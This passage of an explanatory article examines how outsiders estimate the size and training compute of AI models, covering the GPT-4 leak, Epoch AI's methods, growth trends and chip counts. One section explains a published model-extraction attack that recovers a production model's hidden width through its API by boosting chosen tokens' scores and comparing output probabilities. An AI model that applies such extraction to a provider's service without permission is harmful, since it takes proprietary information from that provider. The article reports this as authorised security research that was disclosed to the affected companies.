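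The $63 million cost also appears to have been calculated, since 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days would come to $1.05 to $1.17 per chip-hour, a typical rental price for an A100. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published that January, similarly estimated that training a dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and take 100,000 A100s about three months, or roughly $1.40 per chip-hour.

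If the leaked token count is right, GPT-4 trained on about 46 tokens per active parameter. The count includes two passes through the text and four through the code, so the corpus held at most 6.5 trillion distinct tokens. If the run lasted 90 to 100 days and ended on 8 August 2022, it started between 30 April and 10 May, about a month after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper came out. OpenAI could therefore have taken the paper's advice into account, which Google could not do with PaLM.

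### Evidence from outside the leak

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to an encyclopedia article also called *GPT 4*. This doesn't contradict the $63 million figure, because Altman may have included trial runs, staff or a higher price for the chips. His figure also allows a rough estimate of the training compute that doesn't depend on the leaked parameters, tokens or chip count. At $1 to $2 per A100-hour, $100 million buys 50 to 100 million hours. If all of them went into the final run at 34 percent utilisation, they would give 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

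The same article cites the news site Semafor, whose sources said GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, just over half the number in the later leak.

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the chips used and the length of the run, and labels the estimate "low-precision". *Estimation*, Epoch AI's explanation of its methods, describes the inputs as secondhand reporting and gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" database entry. The 90 percent range for such entries extends to a factor of 31 in either direction, which for GPT-4 would mean between twice and about 2,000 times GPT-3's compute. The range for compute alone may be narrower, because the "speculative" label applies to the least certain of an entry's parameters, dataset size and compute.

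Epoch AI's total is within a few percent of the 6ND result from the leak, but the two aren't independent if the secondhand reports come from the same sources. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still uses the same training time as the leak, 90 to 100 days.

Inflection's disclosures suggest a similar total for GPT-4. The company reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, and that its previous model, Inflection-2, used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's total, and it may have relied on the leak.

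Nvidia, which made the chips, has come close to confirming the size. In a March 2024 keynote, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the example of a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on 25,000 A100s. He didn't call it GPT-4, and he said the run had "apparently" taken three to five months, which sounds like secondhand information.

No firmer figure for GPT-4's size seems to have come out since. *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI included about two weeks of testimony on the company's history, but no figure is known to have emerged from it. In August 2026, 凤凰网 still described 1.8 trillion parameters as an industry guess.

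*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters without qualification, next to GPT-3's published 175 billion. Repeating the GPT-4 figure this way can make it look more certain than it is, so a table that lists both sizes should mark GPT-4's as leaked.

It is much more certain that GPT-4 was the period's largest training run. Its estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is eight times the compute used for PaLM and 67 times that used for GPT-3, so the estimate would have to be eight times too high for PaLM to match it. GPT-4's test results also suggest this. It scored 86.4 percent on the MMLU exam questions, while the best score OpenAI lists for another developer's language model under similar conditions is 70.7 percent, by a further-trained version of PaLM.

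### Matching models by their test scores

Well before GPT-4, OpenAI sold access to models without stating their sizes. Through a programming interface, customers' software could send text to four versions of GPT-3, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and receive the output.

In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI tested these models and compared their scores with those that Brown and colleagues had published for the different sizes of GPT-3. Ada matched the version with 350 million parameters, Babbage 1.3 billion, Curie 6.7 billion and Davinci 175 billion. Later measurements supported the matches for Ada and Babbage.

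This method worked because OpenAI had trained all the models in much the same way, so the main difference between them was size. It fails badly between model families. Someone who inferred size from MMLU scores would have concluded that Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-3, although GPT-3 has two and a half times as many parameters.

An early estimate for GPT-4 went wrong in a similar way. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimates about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens by comparing the loss in OpenAI's chart with the 2020 scaling law. This assumes that loss on computer code is comparable with loss on ordinary language, but code is usually easier to predict, so the loss is lower and the model looks larger. By the 6ND rule, training a dense model of that size would take 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or over 30 years on the 25,000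 A100s in the leak.

Test scores are a better guide to compute than to size. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its score, then takes the median of the estimates from many tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

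The curves also go out of date, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. Curves fitted to models from 2024 would underestimate the compute used to train a model from 2022.

### Recovering a model's width from its outputs

Two studies in March 2024 showed how to find a model's exact width through a public interface. The method relies on the last step in a transformer, where a matrix turns a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the model calculates about 100,000 scores from a much shorter list.

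This limits how much the scores can vary. If the width is 2,048, any other list the model can produce can generally be made by adding together the score lists from 2,048 different prompts in the right proportions. An outsider can therefore collect lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach that point is the width. Rounding errors blur the result slightly, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in a measure of how much each additional list contributes.

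OpenAI's interface returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the full list, but it let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. A researcher could push four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to one that was already likely, and compare their probabilities. Repeating this with other tokens filled in the rest of the list.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried the method on six models with known widths. In five cases the result was exact or off by one. For the smallest version of GPT-2 it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its commercial models for between $1 and $800 each, and OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

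Ada has a width of 1,024 and Babbage 2,048, the same as the GPT-3 versions that Gao had matched them to. The later babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, so models that share a name can differ in size. Carlini and colleagues published these three widths because OpenAI had retired the models. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models they had measured.

The weakness of the method is that width alone says little about size, as a few models from this period illustrate:

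| Model | Width | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | 350 million, if Gao's match is right |
| M6-10T | 1,024 | 10 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 8,192 | 70 billion |
| LaMDA | 8,192 | 137 billion |
| GLaM | 8,192 | 1.16 trillion |

Both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the measurement harder or more expensive.

### GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 is a group of OpenAI models that includes the one behind the first version of ChatGPT, released in late 2022. OpenAI hasn't published a size for any of them. Tables often list 175 billion parameters, on the assumption that OpenAI made them by training GPT-3 further.

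In October 2023, *CodeFusion*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, gave a much smaller figure of 20 billion parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model in the group. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, so many readers took this for an accidental disclosure. The researchers then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had copied the number from a press article and had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

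Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They thought the true width was probably 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would make a model look wider than it is. Most known models with that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo has a similar number of active parameters. The total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts.

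The step from 4,600 to 4,096 is the weakest part of this estimate. It assumes about 500 faulty outputs, and many models, including GPT-3, have widths that aren't powers of two. A width of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measurement without any faulty outputs. With 32 layers, the usual formula would give 8.2 billion parameters instead of 6.4 billion. With either width, 175 billion active parameters would require an extremely deep and narrow model, so that figure is almost certainly wrong for the gpt-3.5-turbo of early 2024. It may still be right for earlier models in the group.

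### Price and speed

A model's price and speed are also evidence of its size. To generate each token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters has to read 2 terabytes per token, or about 66 terabytes per second to produce 33 tokens a second for one user. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, can together read about 27 terabytes per second.

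Patel and Wong used this argument to conclude that GPT-4 couldn't be dense. OpenAI was serving it on A100s at about the speed people read, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, which they considered impossible for a dense model with more than a trillion parameters. But a much smaller dense model could also match that speed and price, so the argument supports a mixture-of-experts design only if other evidence puts the total above a trillion.

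Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used price and speed to compare the sizes of OpenAI's models. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using these figures and a model of what the chips cost to run, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4.

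Erdil warned that the estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o "could easily be off by a factor of 2", since outsiders don't know OpenAI's profit margin or how efficiently its software runs. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the estimate can't be tested. It also depends on the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and any error in the leak would affect it too.

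## How the figures were collected and compared over time

Since 2018, researchers have collected figures for the size and training compute of AI models to measure how fast both grow. The best-known estimates for compute are a doubling every 3.4 months, a doubling about every six months, and growth by a factor of four to five a year. The last two are nearly the same rate, and the first covers a short period that ended in 2017. Estimates of growth in model size depend heavily on which models a study includes. The largest dense models grew slowly in 2021 and 2022, and most of the published growth since then has been in training data and chips.

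### From 15 systems to more than 3,700

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers 15 well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted its operations. Otherwise they used the chip-time method with an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent for GPUs. When they could use both methods, the results were often close. They got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, but 22 and 31 for the much larger Neural Architecture Search project. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

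For their 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems going back to 1952. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example because its paper had over 1,000 citations or a company had deployed it in an important product. Papers from 2020 onwards were too new to assess this way, so Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement. This makes the selection most subjective for the years when GPT-3 and its rivals appeared.

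That collection grew into Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Records* counts 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are marked as notable. Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of several criteria:

- over 5,000 citations
- over a million monthly users
- a state-of-the-art result
- historical significance
- a training cost of over $1 million, or 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost if that is higher

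Staff can also add models at their discretion.

The rules have changed over time, and Epoch AI's pages are not fully consistent. The introduction to its database still gives 1,000 citations as the threshold and defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released, while *Records* uses the top five. Two studies of "notable" or "frontier" models can therefore cover different models.

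### What Epoch AI copies and what it estimates

Epoch AI has a parameter count for 64 percent of its models, training compute for 38 percent and a chip count for only 23 percent. It uses the developer's published figure if there is one. Otherwise, it calculates parameters from the layer dimensions, and compute from either the number of operations or the hardware. It prefers to count operations because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation, typically between 30 and 50 percent.

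Notes in Epoch AI's database show how it calculated its figures. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the estimate based on hardware is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the estimate from the 6ND rule is 8.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI lists 8.1 × 10²³, about halfway between them.

Epoch AI also gives each entry a confidence label. "Confident" means that the values should be within a factor of 3, and "likely" means within a factor of 10. GPT-4 is labelled "speculative". The label describes the least certain figure in an entry, so a model with an exactly known size can be labelled speculative when nobody knows its compute.

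The table compares entries from Epoch AI's list of language models with totals calculated by the 6ND rule. The labels don't show whether two entries measure the same thing, so the last column is inferred from the numbers.

| Model | Compute listed (FLOP) | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Data listed | What the data entry seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 370 billion | Corpus of 499 billion tokens, converted to words |
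| Gopher | 6.3 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 300 billion | Training tokens |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 580 billion | 780 billion training tokens, converted to words |
| OPT-175B | 4.3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 180 billion | Corpus in tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (from the leak) | 4.9 trillion | Leaked 13 trillion tokens, halved for two epochs and converted to words |

The compute entries for Gopher and OPT-175B include recomputation, but the GPT-3 entry doesn't. OPT-175B therefore appears to have taken 37 percent more compute than GPT-3, although the two models have the same dimensions and were trained on the same number of tokens.

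The data column mixes words with tokens, and corpus sizes with training tokens. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes the figures, defines them as unique data points but gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. All conversions in the table use 0.75 words per token.

A few entries have more serious errors or uncertainties. Epoch AI dates "HyperCLOVA 204B" to September 2021, but the paper Naver published that month was on the 82-billion-parameter version. Epoch AI also lists 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, three times GPT-3's total, which would make it the largest run before PaLM. By the 6ND rule, that corresponds to about 640 billion tokens. The listed dataset size is 670 billion, the same as for Baidu's earlier ERNIE 3.0. But Baidu never gave a token count for Titan and published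 its results before training had finished, so the compute figure is probably for a complete run that nobody has documented.

### Compute trends in one unit

A doubling time converts to yearly growth like this:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

| Study and models included | Years | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 large training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
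| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, "large-scale" models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 times |
| Epoch AI, top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| Epoch AI, top ten at release, recent trend | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI, notable language models | 2017–2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5 times |
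| Epoch AI, top ten language models | 2020–2024 | 5.2 months | 5.0 times |

Epoch AI's 2024 study found that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. This agrees with the main result Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022.

OpenAI's rate is much faster mostly because of the years it covers. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the 31 models in their data from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Using twice as many models barely changed the result, but extending the period to 2022 made the doubling time much longer.

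The compute used for the largest training runs had already stopped doubling every 3.4 months when OpenAI published that trend. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest run had not doubled between 2018 and 2021. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, took about two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run by May 2020 would have taken about 370 times as much compute as GPT-3.

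Sevilla and colleagues explained the break by splitting the data in two. They argued that from late 2015 a few companies spent far more on training than anyone else, which started a separate group of large-scale models with a slower trend. They suggested that a chip shortage, engineering difficulties, limited budgets or unpublished models might explain the slower growth. But they had first picked the large-scale models by eye and then set a threshold to match, and they warned that other readings were possible.

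The trend for these models is slow in large part because of two DeepMind Go programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Both used most of their compute to play simulated games and generate training data, so they are poor comparisons for a language model. Because they were early and so large, they flatten any trend line that includes them and later models. In Epoch AI's study, including them lowers the estimate of recent growth among the top ten from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

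The two Go programs also affect which models count as record holders. Sevilla and colleagues list seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 with the Go programs and nine without them, because four other models qualify once the two are removed.

Language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year for a different reason. They started far behind game-playing systems and caught up around 2020, so part of that growth was a one-time gain. Since then, the largest have grown at about the same rate as the largest AI models in general.

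Epoch AI tested its summary growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. At that rate, the largest training run should have reached 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the growth rate. Epoch AI therefore also calculated rates from models released before or around GPT-3, and got 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten. Those rates give a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes GPT-4 but is too wide for a forecaster in 2020 to have made a very precise prediction.

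### The parameter gap

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) did the same kind of study for parameters in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, using 238 notable models. They found that model size doubled every 39 months until 2018 and every 4.2 months from 2018 to 2022, when it grew by a factor of 7.2 a year. The second rate comes from a fit to 129 models from all fields, including image recognition and games, though it is often cited as the rate for language models.

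The fast growth mostly disappears when those 129 models are divided by size. The 102 smaller models, with up to about 20 billion parameters, doubled in size every eight months. The 27 with more than 70 billion showed no trend. A single line through both groups rises steeply because the upper group began only in 2020 with GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model.

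Almost no notable models fell between the groups, from 20 to 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues called this the parameter gap and tested whether it could be chance. They simulated 10,000 sets of models with the same dates and average growth, and measured the widest gap in each. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, which must be an extrapolation, since 10,000 simulations are too few to measure a probability that small. For language models alone the probability was 2 percent, which is much weaker evidence against chance.

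The selection rules made the gap look emptier than it was. Villalobos and colleagues included only the largest model from each paper, which left out the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and the 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA. They also left out a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic because it didn't meet their notability criteria. They argued that these exclusions don't explain why so few papers had a largest model in that range.

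They considered several explanations:

- **Memory for training.** A model of up to about 20 billion parameters can train on one server. A larger one has to be split across servers, which takes a lot of engineering. Having paid for that, a developer may as well build something much larger. The arithmetic supports the threshold, since at 20 bytes per parameter a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s holds at most 32 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. But the developers whom Villalobos and colleagues contacted didn't mention it as a major factor.
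- **Memory for use.** At 2 bytes per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while a 40-billion-parameter model fills it completely. EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion with its model GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta and BigScience also wanted their models to be widely used, though, and built them with over 170 billion.
- **Competition with GPT-3.** Anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text had a reason to match its size, and anyone who didn't could work on a specialised task with a much smaller model. Villalobos and colleagues found this the best supported explanation. They acknowledged that an earlier jump of the same size, by a 2013 model called Word2Vec, had left no gap behind it.
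- **Supercomputers.** Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, had suggested that from about 50 billion parameters, specially built machines became more cost-effective than ordinary cloud hardware. Most of the models on both sides of the gap ran on chips that anyone could rent.
- **Unequal budgets.** Rich companies could afford large models and universities couldn't. But this doesn't explain why the rich companies built hardly anything in between.

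Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years, but it closed sooner. Epoch AI's list includes LLaMA-65B from February 2023, Falcon-40B from March and Yi-34B from November. Training models of these sizes still required several servers, so the memory threshold can't have been the main obstacle. The competition explanation fits best, because DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, had beaten much larger models, so developers no longer needed a model the size of GPT-3 to compete with it.

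### How much the choice of models and dates matters

Fourteen dense models with at least 70 billion parameters, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to GLM-130B in August 2022, also show no clear trend in size. A line fitted to them falls by about 9 percent a year, but the uncertainty ranges from halving to growing by 60 percent a year.

The largest model did grow over the same period, and how fast depends on what counts as a model:

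| Models included | Largest model | Increase over GPT-3 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | PaLM | 3.1 times in 22 months | 1.8 times |
| Mixture-of-experts models too | M6-10T | 57 times in 16 months | about 20 times |
| Demonstrations of hardware too | BaGuaLu | 1,000 times in about two years | about 30 times |

Counting dense and mixture-of-experts models together can also make models seem to shrink over time. Villalobos and colleagues saw an apparent decline in size among the language models above the gap, but it came from a few early mixture-of-experts models such as the Switch Transformer, and the trend was flat without them. Compute is less affected because it depends on active parameters.

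The collection also includes a trillion-parameter model that Nvidia ran only to test its software. The hardware table lists this model, with 3,072 GPUs, alongside finished models. It also lists about 8,000 A100s for Megatron-Turing NLG, although Selene, the supercomputer used to train it, had only 4,480.

The choice of date greatly affects comparisons of compute. Epoch AI records when a model was published, announced or released, not when it was trained. Its date for Gopher is a year after training, and its date for GPT-4, the period's largest training run, falls in 2023. A chart of 2021 and 2022 arranged by publication date therefore ends with PaLM, at eight times GPT-3's compute, while one arranged by training date ends with GPT-4, at about 67 times.

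From GPT-3 to PaLM, the training compute of the largest run grew by a factor of 3.1 a year. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it grew by a factor of 4.5 a year by publication date, and 5 to 7 by training date, depending on when in early 2020 OpenAI finished GPT-3. Each estimate uses only two models, so it is less reliable than a fit to many. The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, even though they all use the same compute figures for the models.

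### Did models start growing again after GPT-4?

In December 2024, Erdil argued that leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4. The best models with downloadable parameters at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, were dense and had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters.

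Erdil gave four reasons for the change. First, demand for AI products grew so quickly after ChatGPT that the cost of running a model began to matter more than the cost of training it. Second, developers had learned from Chinchilla to train smaller models on more data for a given amount of compute. Third, models that reason at length before answering generate many more tokens, which favours small, fast models. Fourth, developers had begun to train on text written by other models, so they could spend additional compute on producing better data instead of adding parameters. Large models could also help train smaller ones to imitate them.

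The Chinchilla effect could happen only once, and Erdil didn't expect demand to jump that fast again. Erdil therefore gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation of leading models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave a 60 percent chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

The forecast about the next generation can't be checked directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the sizes of their leading models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did become much larger in total parameter count. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral, a French company, followed in October 2026 with Mistral Large 4, which has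 a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral released the model's weights later that month.

Between Mistral Large 2 and Large 4, total parameters rose eightfold, but active parameters fell by 60 percent. Kimi K2 has even fewer active parameters, about 31 billion when calculated from Epoch AI's figures for its compute and data.

Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025, has the most active parameters among recent models in Epoch AI's list. Its listed compute and training data imply about 290 billion, nearly the same as the leaked figure for GPT-4 and little more than half of PaLM's 540 billion. So total size rose again among open models, but only to about half of GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion parameters, and their compute per token stayed far below the 2022 level.

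### Parameters, tokens and chips since 2022

Training data has grown much more than model size. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the most for any large dense model of 2022. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, from April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion, 26 times as many, which is growth of 2.9 times a year. 36 trillion is also 120 times the 300 billion tokens typical of 2021.

Training data grew by a factor of 3.5 a year from PaLM to Qwen3, counted in tokens. Epoch AI reports faster growth for language datasets, a factor of 3.7 a year, but that trend covers a longer period and many smaller models. Mixed units also affect such comparisons. Epoch AI's entries give PaLM's data in words and Qwen3's in tokens, so growth between the two models appears to be a factor of 3.8 a year.

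Epoch AI lists 150 trillion data points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, four times as many as for Qwen3. The figure may have been worked out from the model's compute, and it is too uncertain to use as the end of a trend.

Chip counts need converting before they can be compared, because chips became much faster. Epoch AI expresses the size of data centres in H100-equivalents, which its *Largest AI Data Center* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit rate divided by the 1,979 teraFLOP/s of an Nvidia H100. For the older chips in the table below, the 16-bit rate is a fairer basis, since developers trained with 16-bit numbers. An H100's 16-bit rate is half its 8-bit rate, so on this basis an A100 equals 0.32 of an H100, a TPU v4 0.28 and a V100 0.13. By the same method, one of the Grace Blackwell GPUs that Mistral used equals about 2.5 H100s.

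| Training run | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | at most 10,000 V100s | at most 1,300 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 2,240 A100s | 700 |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 1,700 |
| GPT-4 (2022, leaked) | 25,000 A100s | 7,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 16,400 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | 10,100 |

Mistral used fewer chips than Google did for PaLM, but its chips had about six times the combined speed. Their combined speed also exceeded that of the 25,000 A100s said to have trained GPT-4. If they ran at 35 percent utilisation for the roughly two months that Franzen reports, they would have performed about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimates for GPT-4.

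Mistral's run wasn't among the largest of its time. According to Epoch AI, the largest run known in 2026 was the one that trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 24 times the estimate for GPT-4 and about 200 times PaLM's total. At 35 percent utilisation, the run would take about 46,000 H100s for a year, or 92,000 for six months. Either cluster would have at least 27 times the capacity Google used for PaLM.

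The largest data centres have grown faster. Epoch AI puts the largest at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and reports that the record has doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. By mid-2026 the largest was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 700,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it by November. New Carlisle has about 90 times the capacity of GPT-4's reported chips and 410 times that of PaLM's. Those ratios compare a site with a training run, and companies also use their data centres for experiments and for serving customers. Some training runs, however, now use more than one site. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples.

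More chips explain only part of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in the largest runs has grown by a factor of 1.7 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.4 and the length of training by 1.5. More and faster chips together make the hardware in a run about 2.4 times as powerful each year. The rest of the growth has come from longer runs, but Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, so their length can't keep growing at that pace.
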